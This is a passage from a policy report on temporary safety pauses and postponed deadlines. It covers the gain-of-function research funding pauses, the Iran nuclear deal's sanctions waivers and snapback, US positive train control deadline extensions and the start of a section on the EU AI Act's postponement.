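In January 2012 a group of influenza researchers paused some of their own experiments to allow time for agreement on rules, much as the nuclear powers had paused testing in 1958. The American government later paused funding for similar work twice, from October 2014 to December 2017 and from May 2025. The second funding pause was still in force in late November 2026. All three pauses lasted far longer than planned because the permanent rules were late.

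Gain-of-function research alters an organism to give it a new property or to strengthen one it already has. The pauses mainly concerned experiments that could make a dangerous pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease.

### The ferret experiments and the voluntary halt

The H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. In 2011 two laboratories submitted papers describing how they had mutated the virus to spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers commonly use to study how flu spreads among humans. According to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, the laboratories wanted to find genetic markers that show a virus can spread among mammals, so that health officials could watch for them in wild viruses.

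The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the American government, first recommended that the journals remove details that could help someone misuse the work, but it could not require them to. In March 2012 it instead backed full publication of revised versions, unanimously for one paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the other. Epstein (2025) points out in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the affair revealed the United States had no general policy on research that creates viruses capable of causing a pandemic.

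The lead authors and 37 colleagues had meanwhile announced a 60-day halt. They pledged not to do any work that could make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, and not to experiment with the live viruses that already spread between ferrets. They still defended the research as safe and important, and presented the halt as a response to public concern. Sixty days was unlikely to be enough for governments to write rules, and the researchers extended the halt. After about ten months, three leading influenza researchers called for work to resume, and in January 2013 the signatories declared the halt over.

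By then the United States had one new policy and a draft of another. The policy, from March 2012, required extra review of federally funded research that was likely to produce any of seven worrying results in any of 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins. It would have covered the ferret experiments, but, as Epstein notes, it held research that might start a pandemic to the same standard as research with much smaller dangers. The draft dealt specifically with research on making H5N1 more transmissible. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, discussed it with influenza researchers in December 2012 and issued the final version on 21 February 2013, a few weeks after the halt ended. The three researchers who called for a restart had written that the conditions "have been met in some countries and are close to being met in others", and the United States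 was evidently still in the second group.

The 2013 framework set seven mandatory conditions for funding. The first, which Epstein considers the most important, was that the virus must be one that could evolve naturally. If it couldn't, the only likely source of the disease would be the laboratory studying it. The research also had to address an important public health question that no safer method could answer. The framework also moved the decision from the agency that wanted to fund the work to its parent, the Department of Health and Human Services, which could block it.

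This was a real result for a voluntary halt. But the framework covered only research funded by one department, and it applied to only one strain of bird flu until a second was added that August.

### The funding pause of 2014

In 2014 federal laboratories reported that they had shipped live anthrax that was supposed to be dead, found forgotten vials of smallpox, and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. None of these accidents involved enhanced viruses, but the laboratories belonged to NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, whose precautions should have been among the best in the country.

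On 17 October 2014, the White House paused new funding for experiments that might reasonably be expected to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible between them through the air. The pause would last until the government adopted a new policy. The government allowed six months for expert advice and three more to write the policy (U.S. Government, 2014).

In answers to common questions published that November, the U.S. Government (2014) said that NIH had at first identified 18 projects that might fall under the pause and was still discussing with the scientists which of their experiments did. Work under contract had stopped, but work under existing grants was subject only to a voluntary pause, so some government-funded projects could legally have continued. The pause did not cover computer models or experiments on isolated genes.

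An agency head could exempt a project by deciding in writing that it was "urgently necessary to protect public health or national security". Epstein stresses the word "urgently", because necessary research that could wait did not qualify.

The expert advice took 19 months instead of six. The advisory board drew on two public symposia and a contractor's analysis of risks and benefits, and delivered its recommendations in May 2016. The White House issued guidance to departments in January 2017. That December, the Department of Health and Human Services completed its own framework and, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, lifted the pause.

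The 2017 framework replaced the list of named viruses with a general but narrow definition. It applied to research expected to create an enhanced pathogen that was likely both to spread widely and uncontrollably among humans and to cause serious illness or death. Pathogens found in nature did not count as enhanced, however dangerous they were. Most research on dangerous viruses was therefore not subject to this review.

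### The pause that began in 2025

In May 2024 the White House issued a broader policy that combined oversight of enhanced pathogens with oversight of other research that could be misused. Epstein objects that it dropped the requirement that the virus be one that could arise naturally. The policy required only that the benefits justify the pandemic risk, which leaves more room for argument.

In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the existing policy replaced within 120 days, by early September, and suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. NIH announced its first steps within days in its *Implementation Update* (2025). In June it defined the dangerous kind as research that enhances a disease agent's ability to cause illness or increases its transmissibility, according to University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025). The definition doesn't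 mention pandemics, which helps explain why about half of the 40 projects paused in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, a disease that spreads slowly and is treatable. That figure comes from 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site.

The White House approved the replacement on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and that seeks, or has a substantial risk of achieving, any of seven results. These include making a pathogen more transmissible, helping it evade immunity and recreating an extinct pathogen. The policy applies to any biological agent. A second category covers research that could "potentially" produce one of the seven results, which agencies may fund after an independent body has reviewed it and concluded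 that it does not belong in the banned category. Agencies may still fund purely computational research unless it involves certain foreign institutions or researchers.

But the new policy did not end the suspension, which continues until agencies issue guidance and set up the review body. The policy gave them until 18 October 2026 to set up the body. It gives two deadlines for the guidance, 120 days in one passage (17 November) and 180 days in another (16 January 2027). NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gave the deadline as 120 days. On 24 November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still listed the guidance as something to watch for and the NIH projects as paused. In late 2026, American researchers were therefore under a ban but had no working procedure for getting permission to do research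 close to what it prohibited.

### Late rules and what happened in the meantime

| Pause or rule | Planned time | Actual time |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary halt of January 2012 | 60 days | One year |
| Funding pause of October 2014 | Less than a year | Three years and two months |
| Policy ordered in May 2025 | 120 days | More than 14 months |
| NIH guidance under the July 2026 policy | 120 days | Still awaited after 127 days |

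The delays did less damage to safety than one might expect, because the two funding pauses had no fixed end date. They continued until a policy or guidance replaced them, so the restriction stayed in place when the government missed its own deadline. The 2012 halt, by contrast, would have lapsed after 60 days if the scientists had not extended it.

This shifted the harm from delay to the researchers. A laboratory might lose staff or a whole line of work, while officials who were slow to write the rules lost nothing directly. Anyone designing a temporary halt, including the proposed slowdown of AI development, faces the same choice between a fixed end date and an open-ended halt. A fixed end date puts pressure on the people writing the rules, but the protection may end before they finish. An open-ended halt keeps the protection in place, but the people it restricts push for exemptions instead.

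The 2014 pause was poorly prepared for pressure to grant exemptions. A scientist who wanted one began with the official handling the project at the funding agency. Agency staff judged whether the experiment fell under the pause and whether it might qualify for an exemption, and the agency's head made the final decision. The 2013 framework had moved decisions above the funding agency to avoid this conflict of interest. The test of urgency also became easier to meet as the pause went on, because research that could reasonably wait nine months might not be able to wait three years.

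Deciding case by case had an advantage, because nobody in 2014 could have listed every experiment that an outbreak might require. The 2026 policy keeps some of this flexibility but moves the assessment to a single body outside the funding agencies. The body's members must have no conflicts of interest, and it must report on its recommendations every year. It can complete an assessment within 30 days for a declared emergency or a critical national security need. The weakness is that the body can only make recommendations, and the agency still decides whether to fund the work.

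The 2012 and 2014 pauses applied to different groups of researchers. The 2014 pause covered all federal agencies, so a scientist whom NIH turned down could not seek funding from another one. It could only encourage researchers with non-federal funding to stop. The 2012 halt was broader in that its signatories promised to stop regardless of who funded their work, but it did not bind anyone who had not signed.

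The 2026 policy still does not ban privately funded work, which, according to the policy, would take new legislation. But institutions that receive federal life-science funding must look for risky research in their own laboratories and report it each year, even if a private donor pays for it. An institution that breaks the oversight and reporting rules can lose its federal life-science funding for up to five years. This penalty is a serious threat to a university but does not affect a company that never applies for grants.

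Incomplete coverage is less of a problem for a pause in virus research than it was for the pause in nuclear testing. When the Soviet Union resumed its tests, the United States and Britain had a reason to resume theirs. A virologist who sees a foreign laboratory continue may worry about losing a discovery, but the public is still safer if one laboratory stops. If all dangerous experiments are equally risky, halting half of them roughly halves the risk of an accident. A funding pause can therefore still reduce risk when it doesn't cover every laboratory, provided that the work does not simply move to laboratories with weaker precautions.

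### Did the pauses stop useful work?

Many scientists thought the pauses could make people less safe. Before the 2014 pause, a group called Scientists for Science, which included the leaders of both ferret studies, argued that research on dangerous pathogens was essential and could be done safely. Ebola was spreading in West Africa at the time. The advisory board that had reviewed the ferret papers recorded in its October 2014 minutes the argument that such outbreaks show why scientists must study dangerous pathogens, so that they can detect new strains quickly and develop treatments and vaccines (NSABB, 2014).

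If this is right, an exemption from the pause was itself a safety measure, or a permissive exemption in this report's terms. To critics of the research, it was a relaxing exemption, because it let a laboratory create a hazard that the pause was meant to prevent.

The government replied that surveillance would continue. The pause did not cover tests of natural viruses unless scientists could reasonably expect the tests to make the viruses more dangerous. This answers the objection for work that collects viruses and tracks their spread. It is less convincing for experiments that show which mutations are dangerous, because the pause stopped some of them and surveillance is more useful when health officials know which mutations to look for.

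The Cambridge Working Group, the scientists who had called for restrictions in 2014, wanted a comparison with safer methods before anyone created more of these viruses. That seems the right test, but the result differs from one experiment to the next. Work on isolated genes may identify a worrying mutation without producing an infectious virus, but it may not show how the whole virus would behave. Scientists for Science objected that research often has unexpected results, which makes it hard to weigh risks and benefits accurately. But unexpected results can be dangerous as well as useful, so this objection gives little reason to go ahead.

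The objection is stronger against the rules of 2025 and 2026, because they are broader. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology said the new policy would "impede our ability as a nation to address infectious disease threats". Even some supporters of tighter regulation worried that the vague wording would make the rules less clear, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). One of them, the Stanford epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, says in the article republished by 虎嗅网 that the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice.

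The government responds that the policy does not prohibit the development of essential medical products. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* adds that the policy is not meant to impede basic or applied research. But these assurances do little for the paused tuberculosis projects until someone can review those projects.

### The pause that ended in working rules

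Biologists had managed an earlier pause better. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists worldwide to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they understood the hazards. In February 1975 researchers met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the estimated risk, but that the most dangerous experiments should wait. NIH issued guidelines based on this approach in 1976.

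Those guidelines established the biosafety framework for much of today's research, according to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), which proposes to replace them after nearly 50 years. They were also tied to NIH funding, so rules that rely on one funder can still last. In October 1974, months before the Asilomar conference, NIH had set up a committee to advise on the guidelines, and the scientists at the conference gave it something specific to work with.

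The recombinant DNA researchers also had an easier problem. Most of them wanted to resume their experiments and mainly had to decide how. In the dispute over enhanced viruses, some scientists thought that certain experiments should not happen at all, and a scale of precautions could not resolve that disagreement. Recombinant DNA researchers could also use weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory. A scientist studying how well a flu virus can spread cannot make it safe in the same way, because its ability to spread is the subject of the experiment.

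## The Iran nuclear agreement and its renewable sanctions waivers

In July 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from economic sanctions. The agreement, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, depended on seven governments (Iran, the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China) continuing to act together and on the American president continuing to renew temporary exemptions from American sanctions laws. President Donald Trump stopped renewing the exemptions in May 2018. Iran kept to the main limits for about another year and then abandoned them step by step.

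### The bargain

Uranium enriched to a few per cent can fuel a power station, while weapons need about 90 per cent. Under the terms annexed to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, Iran promised that for 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and keep its stockpile under 300 kilograms. It had held about 10,000 kilograms, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which supported the deal. For ten years Iran would enrich with at most 5,060 centrifuges, all of a basic model. It would also let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, see more of its programme than before.

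Iran had to act first. By January 2016 it had eliminated 98 per cent of its uranium stockpile and removed more than 13,000 centrifuges, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2016). The Security Council then ended its earlier sanctions resolutions and the European Union ended its main economic sanctions, so this relief would continue unless somebody acted to stop it. The United States, however, promised only to "cease the application" of its sanctions. The laws behind them remained in place, and the administration would not ask Congress to repeal them until October 2023.

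### Two American deadlines with opposite defaults

Until then, the president had to waive the laws repeatedly. Each waiver lasted 120 or 180 days, depending on the law, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Iran*. Four laws needed waivers, on staggered schedules, according to Crowell & Moring's *President Trump Maintains Iran Sanctions Waivers but Issues Ultimatum* (2018). These waivers were indirectly permissive exemptions, because they allowed the trade that Iran received in return for its restraint.

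A 120-day waiver needed about 23 renewals to last from January 2016 to October 2023, but a planner could judge the risk better from the two presidential elections in that period than from the number of renewals. President Barack Obama, whose government had negotiated the agreement, was never likely to withhold a signature, and the risk rose sharply when a critic of the deal took office. The renewals were therefore not independent. If they had been, and each had a 97 per cent chance, the chance of getting all 23 would have been only about one half.

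Even a waiver in force was less useful to companies because it might soon lapse. A bank considering a ten-year loan in Iran, for example, could hardly rely on permission that might end within four months. In early 2018, the law firm Akin Gump warned companies that they faced more uncertainty over licences to do business with Iran.

A separate 2015 law required the president to certify to Congress every 90 days that Iran was complying and that continued relief was "appropriate and proportionate". Trump refused to certify this in October 2017. His refusal gave Congress a fast procedure for restoring sanctions. Congress did not use it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Options to Cease Implementing the Iran Nuclear Agreement* (2018) records, and the relief continued.

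US sanctions on Iran would return if the president did not renew the waivers by each deadline. Trump renewed them in 2017 despite his objections to the deal. In January 2018 he renewed them again but called it a "last chance" for European governments to fix the agreement's flaws, according to PBS's *Trump waives Iran sanctions, saying it’s ‘last chance’ for nuclear deal* (2018). On 8 May, a few days before the next deadline, he announced that the United States would stop carrying out the agreement.

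President Trump did more than leave one waiver unsigned. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran* (2018) projected that the government would rebuild its sanctions over three to six months. None of this was likely to need approval from Congress. The president alone decided whether to renew the waivers, whereas the missed certification had left the decision to a divided Congress, which did nothing for seven months.

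### Five powers stayed, but could not pay Iran

The other governments stayed in the agreement. Iran's president, Hassan Rouhani, promised that Iran would too, provided it still received the economic benefits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Decision to Cease Implementing the Iran Nuclear Agreement* (2018). The agreement already stated that Iran would treat restored sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part".

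Five of the six powers that had negotiated with Iran were therefore still willing to honor the agreement. But the United States could also punish foreign companies for trading with Iran, and many had more to lose in America than they could gain in Iran. Before the agreement, sanctions had cut Iran's crude oil exports from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to about 1.1 million by mid-2013. The formula for joint conditions treats all participants as equal, but here the United States controlled much of the benefit that kept the agreement in place.

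Britain, France and Germany set up a trading mechanism in January 2019 to get around American sanctions, but the European effort to preserve the agreement's benefits for Iran did not succeed. Iran's oil sales meanwhile depended on another set of temporary exemptions. In November 2018 the United States had given eight countries 180 days to import Iranian oil without penalty, as long as they kept reducing their purchases. In April 2019 it announced that it would not renew these exemptions when they expired on 2 May, according to the Congressional Research Service.

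Six days after the oil exceptions ended, Iran announced that it would suspend some of its commitments and threatened to go further in 60 days unless it got protection from American sanctions. It said it could reverse these steps if sanctions relief resumed. In July 2019 IAEA inspectors confirmed that Iran had exceeded the 300-kilogram limit and was enriching uranium to about 4.5 per cent. Iran began enriching to 20 per cent in January 2021 and to 60 per cent that April. Most of the work of enrichment is done at the lower levels, so getting from 60 per cent to weapons grade takes little more.

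| Protection | Planned end | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on enrichment level and stockpile | January 2031 | Iran exceeded both in July 2019 |
| Wider inspections under the Additional Protocol, an add-on to the basic inspection agreement | None, if Iran ratified the protocol | Iran stopped applying it in February 2021 |
| UN restrictions on Iran's trade in conventional arms | October 2020 | Ended on schedule, while Iran was breaching the nuclear limits |
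| Power to restore UN sanctions | October 2025 | Three European governments used it in August 2025 |
| Basic inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty | None | Still binding, but Iran has kept inspectors out of bombed sites since June 2025 |

The central limits lasted 14 months after the American exit, and the wider inspections lasted 33. The plan weakened in steps, though nobody had designed it to. Iran had an incentive to move slowly while it hoped for European money. The basic inspections came under an older agreement that had no end date and did not depend on sanctions relief.

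### How the snapback worked

The power to restore UN sanctions survived the American exit because each participant held it separately. This power was a snapback, a rule that suspended restrictions return unless there is agreement to keep them suspended. Without it, restoring the sanctions would have required a new Security Council resolution, which Russia or China could have vetoed as permanent members.

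Resolution 2231 reversed the question. The Council would vote on whether to continue the relief, so a veto would bring the sanctions back.

1. A state that participates in the agreement notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" by another participant.
2. If no member submits a draft resolution to continue the relief within ten days, the Council's president must submit one.
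3. The Council votes within 30 days of the notification.
4. If the Council does not adopt the draft, six earlier resolutions on Iran apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

The Council could still decide otherwise, but any permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto that decision too. Germany, which has no veto, could start the Council process, but it then needed an ally to veto the draft resolution keeping the sanctions lifted, or the draft to get fewer than the nine votes required. The agreement also set out a dispute process of about 35 days for participants to complete before going to the Council, so the two steps together took a little over two months.

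The power expired on 18 October 2025, ten years after the agreement took effect. The process took 30 days, so a government that wanted to use the power had to start by mid-September.

The United States made the first attempt to reimpose UN sanctions in August 2020, more than two years after it left the nuclear agreement. In a letter published by the United Nations (2020), it argued that it had left only a political arrangement and still had the right that the Security Council resolution gave it by name. The remaining participants and the Council's president answered that the United States no longer had that right. The UN secretary-general declined to act, and the attempt failed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026).

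In 2018, while it was still a participant, the United States could have invoked the snapback with much better standing than it had after withdrawing. It reimposed its own sanctions instead, as the Federation of American Scientists (2018) noted. To use the snapback, it would have had to accuse Iran of breaking the agreement while the IAEA was reporting that Iran was complying.

### The snapback of 2025

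Britain, France and Germany began the process of restoring UN sanctions on 28 August 2025, about seven weeks before their power to do so expired. South Korea, which held the Council's presidency, introduced the required draft resolution on 8 September, according to the Security Council Report (2025), and the Council failed to adopt it on 19 September. A week later China and Russia proposed extending the arrangement until April 2026. Their draft received four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions, according to FDD (2025), a think tank critical of the deal. It would have failed even without a veto. The old resolutions took effect again at midnight Greenwich Mean Time, the evening of 27 September in New York. They included an arms embargo, asset freezes and a ban on enrichment.

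RFE/RL (2025) reported that Russia denied any snapback had taken place and called attempts to revive the old resolutions void. In October, China, Iran and Russia argued that the three European governments had no standing because those governments had stopped keeping their own commitments and had skipped steps in the dispute process. On this view, Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October. The Europeans had a stronger case than the United States had in 2020, since they had never left the agreement and the resolution requires only notice from a participant that it "believes" another has seriously failed to perform. But winning the legal argument would not make Russia or China enforce the sanctions.

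A committee of Security Council members oversees the sanctions, and a panel of experts is supposed to investigate violations. The committee works by consensus, so Russia and China can block it. According to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026), the committee held no meetings between September 2025 and June 2026 and approved none of the eight experts proposed for the panel. It did consider 13 requests for exemptions from asset freezes, which suggests that some governments were treating the sanctions as in force.

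The panel also has a fixed term, unlike the committee, according to The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly*. On 17 September 2026 the United States asked the Council to extend the panel's term by a year. Eleven members voted in favour, but Russia and China vetoed the extension, according to Euronews' *Russia, China block US push to maintain UN oversight of Iran sanctions* (2026). Under the snapback, the sanctions returned unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, but the panel meant to monitor them still needed a vote to continue. The US government says Russia has since sent Iran attack helicopters and acquired missiles from it in violation of the restored rules, according to VOA.

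The IAEA lost inspection access before the snapback, so the snapback didn't cause that loss. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran suspended cooperation with the agency later that month. Inspectors have since visited some undamaged sites, but none of the bombed ones. A second war began in February 2026 and led to a ceasefire in April, but not to a nuclear agreement. The last IAEA estimate of Iran's uranium enriched to 60 per cent, 440.9 kilograms, dates from 13 June 2025, and the agency can't establish where the material is now, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026).

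In September 2026 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council, where Russia and China can veto any new measure. Iran said it would accept inspections again only as part of a wider diplomatic agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that by mid-November the IAEA was "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared in 2025 but never let the agency inspect.

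### Did the expiry dates doom the deal?

Critics thought the agreement was weak from the start because its limits would end. The cap on centrifuges was due to expire in January 2026 and the limits on enrichment and stockpiles in January 2031. Iran could then have expanded its programme lawfully, with an economy that had recovered from sanctions. In January 2018, Trump demanded that the limits become permanent. He also wanted restrictions on missiles and a response to Iran's support for armed groups, neither of which the agreement covered.

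Another flaw in the dates was that the snapback would expire more than five years before the limit on enrichment. If Iran had broken that limit in 2028, the Council would have needed a new resolution to punish it, and Russia or China could have vetoed one, blocking the strongest collective penalty. The United States and Europe could still have imposed their own sanctions.

Defenders reply that the agreement worked until one party left. *United Nations Security Council Resolution 2231*, a reference article, reports that the IAEA repeatedly found Iran to be complying, including in February 2019, nine months after the American exit. Iran had twice exceeded a limit on heavy water, a material used in some reactors, and both times exported the excess. Defenders also point out that after the limits ended, the Non-Proliferation Treaty would still have forbidden Iran to build a bomb, and the wider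 inspections were meant to continue.

The record supports the defenders' account of what ended the limits. Iran broke the enrichment limit eleven and a half years before it was due to expire, after the United States had withdrawn the sanctions relief it had given in exchange. The critics predicted what Iran would do after 2026 or 2031 if everyone kept to the agreement, and nobody can now test that prediction. Trump's exit led to the loss of the limits much sooner than they would have expired, so it did not solve the problem of expiry.

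But the expiry dates weakened the deal politically, because they made it harder to defend to people who feared what would come afterwards. Even governments that wanted to save the agreement took this objection seriously. In April 2018 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, and the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, offered to work with Trump on what would happen when the limits expired. Iran had refused to renegotiate, and a supplementary deal among the Western powers might have taken many months, but under the waiver schedule they had only until 12 May.

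## Postponed safety deadlines: US train control and the EU AI Act

Relaxing exemptions, which suspend a safety duty, do harm when someone renews them, whereas the Iran agreement broke down after a president stopped renewing an exemption. In 2008 the US Congress gave railways seven years to install a system that brakes a train automatically when its driver makes certain mistakes. Two months before the deadline, Congress gave them at least three more years, and they finished in December 2020, five years late. In July 2026 the European Union postponed the main duties in its AI Act, six days before the first of them would have applied.

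### What the system does and why Congress required it

Positive train control links a computer on the locomotive by radio to trackside equipment and the railway's dispatching office. The computer follows the train's position using satellite signals or transponders in the track, and compares its movement with the limits ahead. If the train is approaching a red signal or a sharp curve too fast, the system warns the driver, then stops the train if the driver doesn't respond. It also protects track workers and stops trains from running through a switch left in the wrong position. It can't prevent collisions at road crossings or the deaths of trespassers, the largest group of people killed on American railways.

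The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, had recommended such systems since 1969. In September 2008, a commuter train passed a red signal at Chatsworth in Los Angeles and hit a freight train. The crash killed 25 people and injured 102, according to the NTSB's *Amtrak Passenger Train 501 Derailment* (2019), a report on a later accident. Congress responded the next month with a law requiring railways to have the system working by 31 December 2015 on main lines that carried passengers or the most poisonous cargoes. The requirement applied to 40 railways and more than 68,000 miles of track.

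### Why the railways were late

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, interviewed 29 railways in 2015. Twenty expected to finish one to five years late, three could not give a date, and only five expected to equip their own tracks on time (GAO, *Positive Train Control*, 2015).

Cost was part of the reason. The industry estimated that the largest freight railways would spend over $9 billion and commuter railways over $3.5 billion. Commuter and small railways named funding as an obstacle, though the largest freight railways did not. One small railway faced a bill of $32 million, as much as it would normally invest in ten years. The system also brought its owners little commercial benefit. A more ambitious version would have let them run more trains and save fuel, but no American railway was installing it, partly because it would have made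 the deadline harder to meet (Congressional Research Service, *Positive Train Control (PTC)*, 2018).

Radio caused another delay. In April 2015 more than half of the commuter railways still lacked the frequencies they needed. The freight companies had bought frequencies, but by 2013 they had put up about 10,000 radio poles without the environmental and historical reviews that the law required. The communications regulator asked them to stop building while it worked out a faster review, and railways told GAO that this delayed them by at least a year.

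The hardest problem was probably that railways run trains on one another's tracks. A locomotive has to work with the system of the line's owner, and 260 other railways used the tracks of one large freight company. Caltrain, a commuter railway near San Francisco, expected to equip its own track and trains by the deadline but still depended on other companies to equip the rest of its route. Sixteen of the 29 railways said that their schedules depended, or might depend, on a large freight company or on Amtrak, the national passenger railway. The railways also depended on the same few suppliers, and the central server software that most of them needed was still in testing a year after they had expected it.

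Fining one railway would have done little about most of these problems. But GAO had warned Congress in 2013 that most railways would probably miss the deadline, and had suggested letting the regulator extend it for individual lines where a railway could show the need. By September 2015 Congress still had not done so. It could now either move the deadline for everyone or leave it in place and accept the consequences on 1 January.

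### The threat to stop the trains

The penalties were modest. The Federal Railroad Administration, the safety regulator, planned to fine railways $25,000, for example, for wilfully failing to equip a stretch of track. Railways worried more about the consequences of an accident while they were knowingly breaking the law. The head of BNSF, one of the largest freight companies, told the Senate that the company had "serious questions whether it should operate" on unequipped lines, according to Agri-Pulse. Claims Journal (2015) reported that BNSF and two other large railways had warned of nationwide disruption to freight and passenger services.

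In a letter to the Senate, the Virginia commuter railway VRE (2015) wrote that if Congress had not extended the deadline by 1 November, it would start planning to end all service from 1 January 2016. It feared that its insurance might not cover an accident, and that the freight companies whose tracks it used might refuse to let its trains run.

The threat to stop service gave the railways an unusually strong position for an industry that had missed a safety deadline. Stopping the trains was the only legal course left to a railway that wasn't ready. A shutdown would also have hurt commuters and shippers on a known date, whereas nobody could predict where or when a delay would lead to deaths. The companies had a strong incentive to exaggerate, and it is hard to know how many would have stopped. But legislators who assumed the companies were bluffing risked being blamed by stranded passengers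 if they were wrong.

Congress put the extension into a short-term highway funding bill, which both houses passed in the last week of October (Fortune, 2015). Of the 29 railways that GAO interviewed, 27 had supported an extension. Several of them had also said that an extension would not change their timetables, so the old deadline had evidently stopped speeding up their work.

### What the extension law added

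The law set a new deadline of 31 December 2018 and allowed railways to apply for up to two more years. The government had to approve the extra time if a railway met the law's conditions, according to the Department of Transportation's *Background*. In return, each railway had to submit a revised plan with a schedule by late January 2016 and report every year on how far it had kept to that schedule. The government had to publish the reports.

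The regulator warned that a railway could pay at least $5,000 a day for failing to submit its plan, according to Transport Topics' *US Regulators Warn Railroads About New Safety Deadline*. But until 2021 the law barred fines for missing the extended deadline itself, as NTSB's *Derailment of Amtrak Passenger Train 188* (2016) notes. The NTSB worried that many tracks would go unprotected for another three to five years. It had wanted progress reports every six months, and the regulator later promised to publish them quarterly.

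By June 2018 about half of the 40 railways were still installing equipment, and most expected to ask for more time, according to GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2018). But the final deadline held. One likely reason is that each railway now had to qualify for extra time separately and in public, so a railway that fell behind could no longer rely on the others being late too. By then the railways had also solved most of the engineering problems, so it is hard to tell how much each factor contributed.

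### The accidents during the delay

Investigators concluded that the system would have prevented two fatal derailments in these years.

| Accident | Timing | Killed | Injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia, May 2015 | Seven months before the original deadline | 8 | 185 taken to hospital |
| DuPont, Washington, December 2017 | Two years after the original deadline, one year before the new one | 3 | 65, including 8 on the road below |

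The Philadelphia crash happened before Congress postponed the deadline, although people often blame it on the postponement. Amtrak equipped that stretch of line with train control by December 2015. The driver had probably lost track of where he was while listening to radio calls about another train, and he entered a 50 mph curve at 106 mph. Existing signals slowed westbound trains before the curve. Amtrak had not given eastbound trains the same protection, because their speed limit on the approach was 80 mph and a train would overturn on the curve only at 98 mph. The NTSB found that extending the signal protection to eastbound trains would also have prevented the crash. Amtrak did that soon after the crash, without waiting for the full system.

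The DuPont derailment is stronger evidence against the postponement. An Amtrak train on its first passenger run over a new route entered a 30 mph curve at about 78 mph and fell onto a motorway. The track and locomotives already had their train control equipment, but the link to the dispatching system was unfinished. The original deadline would have required the operators to finish that link, or get an exception, before carrying passengers on the line, but the new deadline let them open the line first.

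A law Congress passed in December 2015 required passenger railways to make plans for unprotected curves where the speed limit dropped by more than 20 mph, and at DuPont it dropped by 49 mph. At the NTSB's hearing, a board member asked the organisations behind the new service who had been responsible for dealing with the danger of that curve, and nobody answered. In May 2016 the board's chairman, Christopher Hart, had said he feared having to investigate "yet another fatal rail accident" of this kind, according to ISHN's *NTSB*.

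### How one postponement leads to another

A company that expects a deadline to move has less reason to meet it. Suppose that waiting saves a company *S*, that being unready when the deadline takes effect costs it *L*, and that legislators will move the deadline with probability *q*. Waiting pays if

(1 − q) × L < S

If waiting saves $10 million and being caught unready costs $50 million, the company expects to gain by waiting if it thinks an extension is more than 80 per cent likely.

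That probability depends on what the other companies do. Legislators may punish one company that is late, but they are very unlikely to shut down a whole industry. Each company is therefore better off being ready if nearly all the others are, because the deadline will probably hold, and better off being late if most of them are, because it will probably move. This resembles the assurance game. Each extension also gives companies more reason to expect another.

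One large freight company and the industry's trade association told GAO that finishing first could even be a disadvantage. If the regulator granted extensions case by case, a railway that finished early might lose capacity to initial problems with the new system while its rivals ran normally. They therefore argued for giving every railway the same extension.

The calculation leaves out honest reasons for being late, and the railways had many. But the effect on the deadline is the same whether an industry gambled or its suppliers failed to deliver. Exemptions that relax a rule don't always grow. Those for ozone-depleting chemicals mostly shrank on schedule, but the railways' exemption included no steps for reducing it.

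### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act took effect in stages from August 2024. Its most demanding duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which either have sensitive uses such as recruitment or serve as safety components in regulated products such as medical devices. The duties are meant to reduce bias, unpredictable behaviour, inaccuracy, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency. They were due to apply to systems with sensitive uses from 2 August 2026 and to those in regulated products a year later.

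The law describes these duties in general terms and leaves the technical detail to standards. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the law. But the standards were late, and so were many of the national authorities and testing bodies that would check compliance. In November 2025 the European Commission warned that these delays could raise costs significantly, and proposed a postponement as part of the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to simplify EU digital law.

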